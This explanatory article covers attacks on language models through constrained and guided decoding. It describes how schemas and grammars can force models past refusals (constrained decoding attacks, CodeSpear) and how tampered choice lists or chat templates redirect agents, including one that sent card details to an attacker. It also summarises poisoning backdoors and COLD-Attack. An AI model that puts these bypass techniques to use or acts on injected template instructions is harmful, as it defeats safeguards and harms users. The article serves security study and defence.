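# Attacks on language models through guided and constrained decoding

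## How constraints and guides steer a model's text

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks one. Constrained decoding forbids some of the candidates, while guided decoding changes their probabilities. Both work while the model is writing and don't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers adopted these methods mainly to get output that other software can read. The same methods can also push a model towards text it was trained to withhold, and researchers have built attacks that do this.

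### From scores to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary sizes of some common open-weight models: about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3, 151,000 for Alibaba's Qwen series and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

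Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Write x for the text so far (the prompt plus whatever the model has already written), z(v) for the logit of token v, and T for a setting known as temperature. Then

p(v | x) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens and a high one spreads it out. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability at every step, even one that would be absurd in context.

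The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the earlier tokens. The opening of an answer therefore has a good deal of influence on the rest.

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to choose a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce flat, repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling first discards all but the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Ordinary decoding therefore already removes candidates and renormalises, but it relies only on the model's own ranking, whereas a constraint adds a criterion from outside the model.

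### One step under a constraint

A constraint defines a set L of complete outputs that count as valid. It might contain two words, or every well-formed JSON document with certain fields. At each step a program usually called a grammar engine has to work out which tokens could come next without making a valid output impossible. Li and colleagues define that set as follows, with w for the output so far (leaving out the prompt) and V for the vocabulary:

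C(w) = { v in V : there is some continuation y such that w followed by v followed by y is in L }

The list of tokens in C(w) is the mask. The engine reads the output so far, computes the mask, and sets the logit of every token outside it to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero and shares out the whole of the probability among the rest. In symbols, the new distribution q is

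q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Σ p(u | x) for v in C(w), and q(v | x) = 0 otherwise

where the sum now runs only over the tokens u in C(w). The decoder draws a token from q, appends it to the text, and the engine starts again.

The mask must be recomputed before each token. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates this with a schema for an object that has one field, "value". At the start, `{` and `{"` are both valid tokens, since one token can cover more than one symbol of the grammar. Once the model has written `{"val`, another opening brace is no longer valid.

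Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and is asked what a guest would like to drink. The constraint allows "tea" or "coffee", and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Logit | Probability without constraint | Logit after mask | Probability after mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maybe | 3 | 0.644 | −∞ | 0 |
| tea | 2 | 0.237 | 2 | 0.731 |
| coffee | 1 | 0.087 | 1 | 0.269 |
| juice | 0 | 0.032 | −∞ | 0 |

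Without the mask, the model would most often answer "maybe". The mask removes "maybe" and "juice", which together hold about 68% of the probability, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.324. "Tea" remains 2.7 times as likely as "coffee". Even if the two had started with a combined probability of one in a million, the output would still be one or the other, in the same ratio.

Over several steps, the mask can favor an answer that the model would rarely write on its own, because C(w) depends only on whether a valid continuation exists, not on how probable that continuation is. Suppose the constraint allows two answers, "green tea" and "black coffee". The model gives "green" a probability of 0.9 and "black" 0.1. After "green" it would nearly always write "juice" and gives "tea" only 0.01; after "black" it gives "coffee" 0.9. Without the constraint, "black coffee" (0.1 × 0.9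 = 0.09) is ten times as likely as "green tea" (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009). Under the mask, the model still writes "green" 90% of the time, and the engine then forces "tea", so the less likely answer becomes the usual output. Constrained decoding therefore differs from letting the model write freely and keeping only the valid answers, and it can commit the model early to a text that it would hardly ever have completed.

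### What a constraint can express

The simplest constraint is a choice list. JSON Schema, the standard notation for describing JSON data, defines one with the keyword "enum". A weather example in OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, requires the temperature unit to be "F" or "C". Choice lists suit classification, where a program needs only one label from a known set.

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. OpenAI's example is a username that must begin with an @ sign and continue with letters, digits or underscores. An engine can enforce such a pattern with a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states, each with its own list of acceptable next characters. The machine needs no memory beyond its current state.

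A JSON schema describes a whole record: its fields, the type of each, and which are required. Google's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a cookie recipe, whose schema requires a name, a list of ingredients with their quantities, and a list of instructions, and allows an optional preparation time in whole minutes. The schema largely determines the braces, commas and field names, so at many steps the mask leaves the model only a few tokens to choose from. But inside a free-text field, such as an instruction in the recipe, the model can write almost anything.

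The most expressive of the four is the context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. A grammar for sums might define an expression as a number, two expressions with a plus sign between them, or an expression in parentheses. Parentheses can then nest to any depth, and the engine has to keep track of how many are open. A finite-state machine cannot do this in general, so engines use a push-down automaton, which adds a stack. Programming languages need grammars of this kind, and so do recursive schemas, such as OpenAI's example of a web page built from components that contain other components. OpenAI cited recursive schemas as its reason for converting every schema into a context-free grammar instead of a regular expression.

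Any choice list can be rewritten as a regular expression, and any regular expression as a context-free grammar, so an engine that handles grammars can handle all three. But some real JSON Schemas contain conditions that no context-free grammar can express.

### Engines and their speed

The obvious way to compute a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary with a parser at every step. For Gemma 3, that means some 262,000 checks per output token, which can slow a small model badly. Li and colleagues describe the usual shortcuts. If a token is invalid, every longer token that begins with it is also invalid, so the engine can skip them all. For each parser state, the engine can also sort tokens in advance into those that are always valid, never valid, or valid depending on what is deeper in the stack. It then needs to check only the last group while the model runs. Their own method precomputes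 that group as well, and they report masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines on complex programming-language grammars and up to 30 times faster on JSON. The method requires preprocessing, which can be considerable for a complicated grammar, though users can share the result.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) lists Outlines, XGrammar, Guidance and SGLang as representative open-source systems. Guidance computes the masks with a separate engine, llguidance. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can attach such an engine and supply any constraint they like.

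### Why developers want constraints, and how well they work

A program that expects JSON will fail on a stray comma. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the problems the feature is meant to prevent: syntax errors, missing fields, values of the wrong type, and the extra code developers write to catch these errors and retry. In OpenAI's launch figures, gpt-4-0613, a 2023 model, followed the schema less than 40% of the time on the company's own test of complicated schemas. The newer gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained on such schemas, reached 93%. A 7% failure rate is tolerable in conversation but awkward in a system that makes thousands of calls an hour. Adding the mask brought the newer model to 100%.

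The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so a model under a perfect schema can still put the wrong number in the right field. Even the form is less reliable in practice than in principle. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models of late 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) to extract data from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then through each provider's structured-output mode. Valid results fell from 51% of 210 attempts to 37%. A single schema, for résumés, accounted for 26 of the net loss of 30 valid results. Every provider rejected it in structured-output mode, although the models had often followed it when it was in the prompt. The drop therefore mostly reflects which schemas the providers accept, and is poor evidence that invalid tokens get past a mask.

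*Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found similar gaps across 9,558 real-world schemas, and some popular implementations covered as few as half of them. Letting the model write freely, checking the result, and returning any errors to it for another attempt covered 95% and typically added one to three seconds. Developers who only want valid JSON may not need a mask if the delay is acceptable.

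### Which services offer structured output

By 2026 the three largest American model providers all let customers send a constraint with the prompt. Ferguson and colleagues say all three features use constrained decoding.

OpenAI offers structured output on its recent models, starting with GPT-4o, and recommends GPT-5.6 for new projects. A schema may contain up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 listed choices. Its names and fixed values may total up to 120,000 characters, enough for a fair amount of prose.

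Anthropic added the feature later, announcing a public beta in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) on November 14, 2025. General availability followed on February 4, 2026. The current documentation lists support for all Claude models, through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic compiles each schema into a grammar, keeps the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use, and abandons any compilation that takes longer than 180 seconds. The feature accepts choice lists and simple regular expressions but not recursive schemas. It also adds an explanation of the expected format to the model's instructions, so the constraint is applied through the instructions as well as the mask.

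Google accepts JSON schemas for its Gemini models and gives examples for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It suggests using the feature for extracting data, classifying text, and building agents, which are systems in which a model calls other software and must format each call correctly.

The spread of this feature changes who can intervene in decoding. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups ways of changing a model's behaviour without retraining by whether they act on the input, the model's internal states, or the output. It treats methods that act on the output as usable only with open-weight models, because they need access to the logits. Structured output is a partial exception, since a customer without that access can still have the provider set nearly all of the logits to minus infinity.

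### Guides

A guide is a second model or a scoring function that raises or lowers the probabilities of tokens but, unlike a constraint, forbids none. DExperts, an early example that Wang and colleagues describe, makes a model's text less toxic by favouring tokens that have a high probability under an "expert" model and a low probability under an "anti-expert" model. Commercial services do not generally let customers attach their own guides, so guides are mostly used by people who run the model themselves.

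### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

After its first round of training, on text collected in bulk, a model will continue a harmful request much as it continues a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses and on human judgements of its answers. Safety alignment is the part of this further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. When a model declines a request, its answer is called a refusal. Models can also wrongly decline harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

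Safety alignment changes the logits in the softmax formula so that, after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal are very probable and tokens that begin a compliant answer are very improbable. The compliant tokens remain possible because softmax never assigns a probability of zero. A mask can set a token's probability to zero, and whoever writes the constraint chooses which tokens to exclude. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow refusals to depart from the customer's schema, but this is the provider's design decision, not part of constrained decoding itself.

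A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Most jailbreaks are prompts: role-play, disguised wording, or strings of characters found by automated search. To measure how well one works, researchers take a fixed set of harmful requests, apply the attack to each, and compute the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = number of requests that yield harmful content / number of requests tried

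When a study covers hundreds of requests and several models, researchers usually have another language model, called the judge, decide which answers are harmful using written criteria. Evaluations that don't test for harm use judges too. Ferguson and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether an extracted company name matched the correct one, and they counted a match when the score reached 0.7. The judge could optionally be told that "Inc" and "Incorporated" are equivalent. A different threshold or different instructions would have given different results on the same answers.

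The same holds for an ASR, and errors by the judge matter most when the true rate is low. If an attack succeeds on 2 requests in 100, and the judge catches both but also labels 5% of the harmless answers as harmful, the measured ASR will be about 7%, more than three times the true rate. Crude judges that only check for the absence of a refusal can also overcount, because a rambling answer may not refuse and still be useless to the attacker.

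ASR also depends on the choice of requests. Si and colleagues found that studies use different test sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and that these sets differ in what they count as unsafe; some include copyright violations alongside dangerous content. We may therefore learn little about which attack is stronger by comparing an ASR of 60% on one set with 40% on another. Comparisons are much more reliable within a single study, where the requests, the judge and the models stay the same and only the attack changes.

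## What a guidance attack is, and how it differs from a poisoned model

A customer who can send a schema along with a prompt can influence the model's answer in two ways. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe them with two terms from computer networking. The data plane is the conversation, meaning the prompt and the answer, and the control plane is the constraint on the answer's form. Ordinary jailbreaks work in the data plane, and existing defences monitor it almost exclusively.

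Zhang and colleagues call an attack through the control plane a constrained decoding attack and divide it into two stages. In control-plane injection, the mask forces the output into a state the attacker has chosen, which may be a fixed sentence or a structure whose parts look harmless individually. In model-driven semantic continuation, the model continues coherently from the existing output once the constraint allows free text.

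The mask may need to fix only a few words of the output. Suppose a schema for restaurant reviews has two fields, a headline that can only be "The soup was cold" and a free-text body. The engine forces the headline, and the model then writes a body that will most likely complain about the soup, even if the prompt only asked for a review of the restaurant. An attacker who wants harmful content therefore doesn't need to know the details in advance, because the model supplies them.

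### An exact definition

A guidance attack uses a constraint or a guide to cause harmful output that neither the prompt alone nor the weights would have caused. Deciding whether the constraint or guide was the cause requires a test, because every answer depends on the model, the prompt and the decoder together.

Write θ for the weights, x for all the text the model reads before it answers, and D for the decoding rule. Let H(θ, x, D) be the probability that the output is harmful, and let D₀ be ordinary decoding, which relies on the model's own probabilities alone. With θ as the developer released it, a guidance attack is a case where

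H(θ, x, D) is high and H(θ, x, D₀) is low

In a prompt jailbreak, the attacker changes x, and harm is likely even under D₀. If the customer prefills the answer by typing its opening words, those words count as part of x. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes θ. "Harmful" has to include output that does damage when other software acts on it, such as an order to the wrong company, even if the text itself is innocuous.

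Zhang and colleagues' results for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's gpt-4o fit the definition. When they sent the harmful requests in AdvBench as ordinary prompts, about 1% succeeded. When they moved the requests into the schema and left only a bland prompt, all of them succeeded, provided that no filter inspected the schema. The bland prompt asks for nothing harmful, so H(θ, x, D₀) is low. The model's safety alignment was also working, since it stopped nearly all of the same requests when they arrived in the data plane.

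A schema can affect the model in two ways, which complicates the test. The engine turns it into a mask, which changes D. Some providers, including Anthropic, also describe the format in the model's instructions, which changes x. Switching the mask off while leaving the description in place would separate the two effects. If the harmful output persisted, the schema would have been acting only as a prompt. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by how the input is sent, so they assign anything sent as a schema to the control plane. But one of their own attacks keeps some of its content in the schema's properties or descriptions. A mask does not enforce a description, so this attack probably works partly as prompt text.

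### Comparison with poisoning and backdoors

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines poisoning as changing part of a model's training process so that the model behaves maliciously. *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Wang and Arora, 2025) describes a backdoor as a hidden pattern, embedded in a model during training, that only certain "trigger" inputs activate. For example, an attacker might train a model to recommend a bad investment whenever a question mentions a certain bank. A poisoned model and a model under a guidance attack can produce identical text, but they differ in most of what a defender would want to know.

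| | Guidance attack | Poisoning or backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malicious behaviour is | In the constraint or guide, outside the model | In the weights |
| Access the attacker needs | Control of the constraint for a request, or of the decoder | Control of training data, the training process or the weights |
| When it acts | At each step while the constraint or guide is active | Whenever the trigger appears, or all the time if there is no trigger |
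| After someone removes the constraint | Ordinary behaviour returns in a new conversation | The behaviour remains |
| What an inspection of the weights shows | The same file that the developer released | Altered weights, if a clean copy exists for comparison |

Even in a guidance attack, the ability to write harmful text comes from the model's weights, since safety alignment doesn't erase it. The weights don't link the harmful behaviour to a particular circumstance. An attacker has to add that link through training to create a backdoor, but doesn't need it to attack with a constraint.

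The poisoner may not need much data. Feedbagel's *Study Finds LLM Poisoning Attacks Require Only ~250 Documents* (2025) summarises an October 2025 paper in which about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the documents must be in the training set before training ends, and the attacker must then wait for someone to release the model. A guidance attack can begin with an ordinary customer account. Zhang and colleagues reached all 13 of their models through the kind of interface customers use. They left out Anthropic's models because its interface had no schema-based constraint at the time. Anthropic has since added one, so its customers now have the same kind of access, but that doesn't necessarily mean the attacks would work there.

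Some attack research assumes that attackers lack this access. In *When LLMs Copy to Think*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) study trigger strings that an attacker hides in program code, hoping a model will copy them into its reasoning. They assume that a practical attacker controls only the code, not the user's instruction or decoding. This is reasonable for a stranger who plants code in a public repository, but not for anyone who writes the schema.

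Poisoning has a greater reach than a guidance attack. One successful attack on a training set affects everyone who later uses any copy of the model and happens to supply the trigger, and the attacker need not be present. A constraint affects only the answers that somebody applies it to. A user may apply it to a single request, while a company that serves a model to the public may apply it to every request.

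Removing a constraint restores D₀ immediately, but text generated under the constraint may remain in the conversation. That text becomes part of the input x for the model's next answer, so the table specifies a new conversation. Zhang and colleagues exploited a similar effect by taking harmful text from a weaker model and including it in a later constraint on a stronger one.

Inspecting the weights is a weak check against either attack. In a guidance attack, the weights file matches the developer's release, so only tests that include the constraint can reveal the problem. With a poisoned model, comparing files helps if the attacker altered the model after its release. If the poison was in the developer's own training data, there is no clean version to compare against, and tests that don't include the trigger may show only normal behaviour.

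*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, instead puts direct changes to a model's parameters, activations and configurations in a single class, "model manipulation". This makes sense for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it or alter its decoder. But it fits hosted models poorly, because a customer can send a schema but can't change the parameters. It also groups attacks that need different remedies. A defender can delete a malicious constraint, but has to retrain or replace a poisoned model.

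### The user against the model's safeguards

Whether a constraint is an attack, and on whom, depends a good deal on who sets it. In most of the experiments, the user sets it to get text that the provider has trained the model to withhold. The attack targets the model's safeguards, and the eventual victims are anyone harmed by how the text is used.

The attacker has to send the constraint with each request, so the provider can inspect it every time. The provider has no such opportunity with poisoned training data, which may have arrived years earlier among billions of harmless documents. But the provider can't assume an unusual schema is hostile, because paying customers routinely send complicated ones.

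Guidance attacks probably matter more for hosted models than for open-weight ones. A person with the weights can already fine-tune the safety alignment away, so a constraint only saves some effort. A customer of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service, and the provider can screen the training data.

### A third party against the user

In an agent, the constraint often comes from someone other than the user, who may never see it. The maker of a tool writes a schema describing a valid call to the tool, and the agent's software passes the schema to the model's provider. Zhang and colleagues name three settings where a service or an agent's backend often supplies the schema: Cursor, a programming assistant; LangChain, a library for building agents; and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

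Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order coffee from the cheapest supplier. The ordering tool's schema has a "supplier" field with a choice list of three companies: Alder, Birch and Cedar. Birch is the cheapest. The model reads the price list and gives Birch a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.05. (For simplicity, each name is one token.) Then somebody edits the choice list.

| Supplier | Full list | List without Birch | List with Alder only |
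|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Birch | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Cedar | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every order goes to Alder because only Alder is on the list. The manager's prompt is harmless, and the model has read the prices correctly. The output is a valid JSON order for coffee, so a filter for dangerous content would not flag it. OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model depart from the schema to refuse a request, but that doesn't help here because safety alignment does not train a model to refuse to buy coffee.

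The order of the fields affects whether anyone notices the attack. If the schema asks for a free-text reason before the supplier, the model may well write that Birch is cheapest, and the engine will then force "Alder" as the supplier. An attentive reader could spot the contradiction. If the reason comes after the supplier, the model has to explain a choice that the mask forced, and it may write something plausible about quality or delivery times.

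A list with one supplier does not prove an attack, since the schema may be enforcing an exclusive contract between the company and Alder. It is an attack only if neither the manager nor the manager's employer agreed to the restriction. The schema does not record whether they did. They may have approved the tool when the list had three names, before an update removed two of them. Comparing the schema with the approved version would reveal the change, if somebody had kept a copy.

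Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks consist of requests for harmful content, so their success rates provide little evidence about this kind of attack. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on a counterpart that uses text instead of a mask. The attacker alters the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects. In one experiment, each agent had several legitimate tools and one malicious tool, and the altered template added an instruction to prefer the malicious one. The attack succeeded in 83% of episodes with Mistral-8B. With GPT-OSS-20B it succeeded in about 34%, compared with 17% with an unaltered template.

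Whether a model follows an added instruction depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. A choice list with one entry would have produced the attacker's selection every time, on any model, if the engine enforced it correctly. A tampered schema is therefore more reliable than a tampered instruction, but it can control only the fields it defines. The coffee order is an invented example.

### The host of the model

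The host is whoever runs the decoder, such as a cloud company or an employer with its own servers. A host can apply a mask or a guide to every answer without telling anyone. Guides suit hosts because, unlike masks, they don't make any choices impossible, which would be evidence of interference. In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, for instance, a small unsafe model guides a larger one.

A dishonest host could leave all three coffee suppliers on the list and add 3 to Alder's logit. This would multiply Alder's odds by e³, or about 20, and raise its probability from 0.05 to about 0.51, so Alder would receive roughly half of the orders. No single order would be proof of tampering, because the model sometimes chose Alder anyway.

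The host might even publish a correct checksum to show that it is running the developer's own weights. A customer could look for interference by sending the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers. A shift as large as the one in the example would show up after a few dozen orders, while a small one might take thousands. The customer would also need to try the right prompts, because a host could apply the guide only to coffee orders.

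A malicious host can use other methods besides guidance, which is often not the easiest. The host could swap in different weights or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing the system prompt alone persistently influenced a model's behaviour.

Fogel and colleagues' own attack needs less access than this, since it works for someone who distributes a model but never runs it. Many people download open-weight models as GGUF files, which contain both the weights and the chat template. Volunteers, rather than the original developers, make most of these files. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the template. When the user's message contains a particular phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction before the conversation. Otherwise it produces the same prompt as the original.

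The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. An instruction to give subtly wrong answers reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present. Without the phrase, accuracy hardly changed. They also gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task at a mock store. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual.

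*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the altered template places an instruction after the system prompt. Both are prompt attacks delivered through the template. Like guidance attacks, they leave the weights alone, but they change only the text that the model reads. The decoder works normally and every token remains possible, so in the notation above the attacker has changed x and left D₀ in place.

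Tampered templates are still relevant to the risk from tampered constraints, because a default schema or decoder setting could travel in the same kind of package. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. The site's scanners, which look for malware and unsafe code, did not flag the files, and the researchers later removed them. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote about it. Their demonstration shows that a tampered template could get past the scanners, but it is not evidence that criminals have planted one.

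### A poisoned model that responds to an output limit

The definition is harder to apply when an attack involves both training and output limits. In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (first circulated as *Talk Too Much*), He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) poisoned models to comply with harmful requests when the user also asked for a short answer. Most backdoors use an odd word or a fixed phrase as the trigger, which a filter can look for. But ordinary users ask for short answers all the time, often to save money, since providers charge by the token.

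The attacker in this study can add examples to a training set but cannot control the model during or after training. He et al. mixed poisoned examples into a set of 2,000 and used many different wordings for the length requests, so that the trained model would respond to the general idea of a short answer. They then tried 200 different instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models accepted at each proportion of poisoned examples.

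| Model | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 15.4% | 57.5% | 85.3% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2% | 38.1% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 91.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and accepting a request is a looser standard than giving useful harmful content. However, GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answers of the most heavily poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo an average harmfulness score of 4.5 out of 5. The attack also worked with other triggers, such as a request to answer in French.

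The poisoned weights are responsible for the harm here, because a clean model would normally refuse a harmful request however short an answer the user wanted. This is therefore not a guidance attack, which by definition holds θ at what the developer released. It resembles one because the harm largely disappears without the length limit. When nobody asked for a short answer, models with 5% poisoning accepted fewer than 4% of the harmful requests.

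The limit is also a sentence in the prompt, not a constraint on decoding. A hard cap in the serving software would not ordinarily trigger the backdoor, because the software just stops the text at a certain length and the number is never part of the model's input. A schema could be a trigger if the provider describes it in the model's instructions, but that would still be poisoning, since the same schema would do nothing to a clean model.

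A guidance attack is easier to undo than a poisoned model, because a host who discovers a malicious constraint only has to delete it. Further training may not remove the attack from a poisoned model. He and colleagues trained a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo further on ten normal examples and ten safety examples, going through them eight times, and its acceptance rate under the length condition fell from 94.3% to 76.8%. Twenty examples is a small number, and more thorough training might work better.

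### Guided decoding that writes a prompt

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, use guided decoding as a tool for writing jailbreak prompts. Earlier automated methods tended to produce strings of gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring how improbable the text is. Guo and colleagues wanted prompts that read like normal English and could also meet further requirements, such as a certain tone or a position between two given sentences. They state the problem as a search for a text y that satisfies every one of a set of conditions:

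c₁(y) = 1, c₂(y) = 1, …, cₘ(y) = 1

Here c₁ requires that y succeed as an attack, c₂ requires that it be fluent, and the rest are any other conditions the attacker sets. The method turns the conditions into a score and adjusts a sequence of logits, with some random noise, to improve that score. It then converts the logits into readable words, guided by a language model. The method requires a model whose internals the attacker can inspect.

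The target receives the finished prompt as ordinary text and decodes its answer as usual. The constraints apply only to the attacker's own writing, so from the target's side this is a prompt jailbreak in the data plane. Guo and colleagues report that their prompts transfer between models, and their tests include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A guidance attack on the target would have required some control over the target's decoder. The two attacks therefore need different defences, and a provider that removed structured output would not stop COLD-Attack.

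### Sampling temperature

Changing the temperature alters the decoder but not the prompt or the weights, so it comes closer to a guidance attack. Suppose only two openings are possible after some request, a refusal with a logit of 5 and a compliant answer with a logit of 0. The compliant opening has a probability of 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 7.6% at a temperature of 2. Someone who asks ten times at the higher temperature would have a 55% chance of getting at least one compliant opening, compared with about 6.5% at the lower temperature.

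This can weaken a safeguard. But temperature, like top-k and top-p sampling, adds no criterion from outside the model. It applies the same operation to every logit and never changes their order, so the refusal remains the likelier opening at any setting. An attacker cannot use temperature to make the model favor one supplier over another. Zhang and colleagues also list changes to decoding parameters separately from their own attacks. One could reasonably call all of these decoding attacks and reserve "guidance" for those in which someone supplies a constraint or a guide.

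### Bugs in the software

A schema can also crash the grammar engine, or keep it busy for so long that other customers have to wait. Anthropic limits the second problem by allowing at most 180 seconds to compile a schema. These attacks may be serious for anyone who depends on the service, but they are not guidance attacks, because the model doesn't write anything harmful and may not write anything at all.

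Guidance attacks are harder to fix than most crashes without changing what the software is for, because an engine that faithfully enforces a malicious schema is working as intended. Zhang and colleagues ran one of their attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with two grammar engines, XGrammar and Outlines, and two serving systems, vLLM and SGLang. It succeeded consistently in all the combinations, apart from some runs in which Outlines produced empty or repetitive output. The test covered only one small model, but the result is what we would expect from the mechanism.

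Chat templates provide a parallel. In 2024 a security researcher disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for running open-weight models, that let a malicious template run any code on the user's computer. The maintainers patched it, but Fogel and colleagues point out that a fully patched system is still exposed to templates that only add an instruction to the prompt, since templates are meant to add text to the prompt.

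## Constraints that leave no room for a refusal

A constraint can lead to harmful output even when it contains nothing malicious. In the earlier example of a guest choosing a drink, the mask removed the model's most likely answer, "maybe". When the most likely answer is a refusal, an ordinary constraint can remove that too. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) introduces an attack called CodeSpear that exploits this. The attacker asks for malicious code and switches on a standard grammar for a programming language such as Python. Developers normally use these grammars to prevent syntax errors.

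### Why a code grammar removes the refusal

The argument behind CodeSpear has four premises:

1. Safety alignment teaches a model to refuse in ordinary prose. After a harmful request, refusals such as "I cannot assist with that" hold nearly all of the probability.
2. A programming-language grammar excludes prose. If R is the set of refusals and L is the set of valid programs, R and L have no members in common.
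3. The mask rescales whatever remains to sum to one, however small its total was.
4. Alignment hasn't taught the model how to behave safely when it can write only code.

If all four hold, the model will probably write the program it would otherwise have refused to write.

Suppose a model has three possible openings after a harmful request. A refusal has probability 0.97, and two openings that begin a program have probabilities 0.02 and 0.01. The grammar's mask removes the refusal, and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.03, raises them to 0.67 and 0.33. The model's weights haven't changed, and without the grammar it would still refuse the same request 97 times in 100.

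CodeSpear fits the definition of a guidance attack because adding the grammar changes only the decoding rule D, not the prompt or the weights. The grammar is also unlikely to be acting as a prompt, as a schema containing a harmful request might, because a standard Python grammar is unrelated to the request.

### Masking and conditioning

Rejection sampling lets the model write freely many times and keeps only the valid answers. This produces the model's own distribution conditioned on validity, in which the valid answers keep their original proportions. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking can produce a very different distribution.

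The difference comes from what each method takes into account when it chooses a token. Let h(x) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text x, will finish with a valid output. Write xv for the same text with the token v added. The correct conditional probability of v is then

r(v | x) = p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives this formula from Bayes' rule and calls h the survival probability. A mask uses a cruder version, setting h(xv) to 1 if any valid continuation exists and to 0 if none does, then rescaling. A token that would lead to a valid output once in a million attempts therefore gets the same h as one that nearly always would.

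This can matter a lot. In the earlier choice between "green tea" and "black coffee", the survival probability is 0.01 after "green", which the model rarely followed with "tea", and 0.9 after "black".

| First word | Probability without constraint | Survival probability | Product | After conditioning | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| black | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.1 |

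Conditioning produces "black coffee" 91% of the time, and masking produces it 10% of the time.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, adapted from Park and colleagues. A grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. If the model assigns every five-digit string of zeros and ones the same probability, each of the 17 valid strings should come up 1 time in 17. Under the mask, 00000 comes up half the time, because the model writes an initial 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

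Park and colleagues tried the same grammar on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time without a constraint, but only 30% of the time under the mask. Both the request and the grammar were harmless, and many valid strings would have satisfied the request.

Calculating h exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical, as *GrammarRL* (2026) also notes, so researchers approximate it. Park and colleagues sample repeatedly and record how much probability the mask removes along each path, which gradually improves their estimate of h. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar to predict which tokens are likely to lead to valid outputs. In their tests, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer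 to the correct one than masking did, measured by KL divergence. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while Park and colleagues' took up to 20 times as long.

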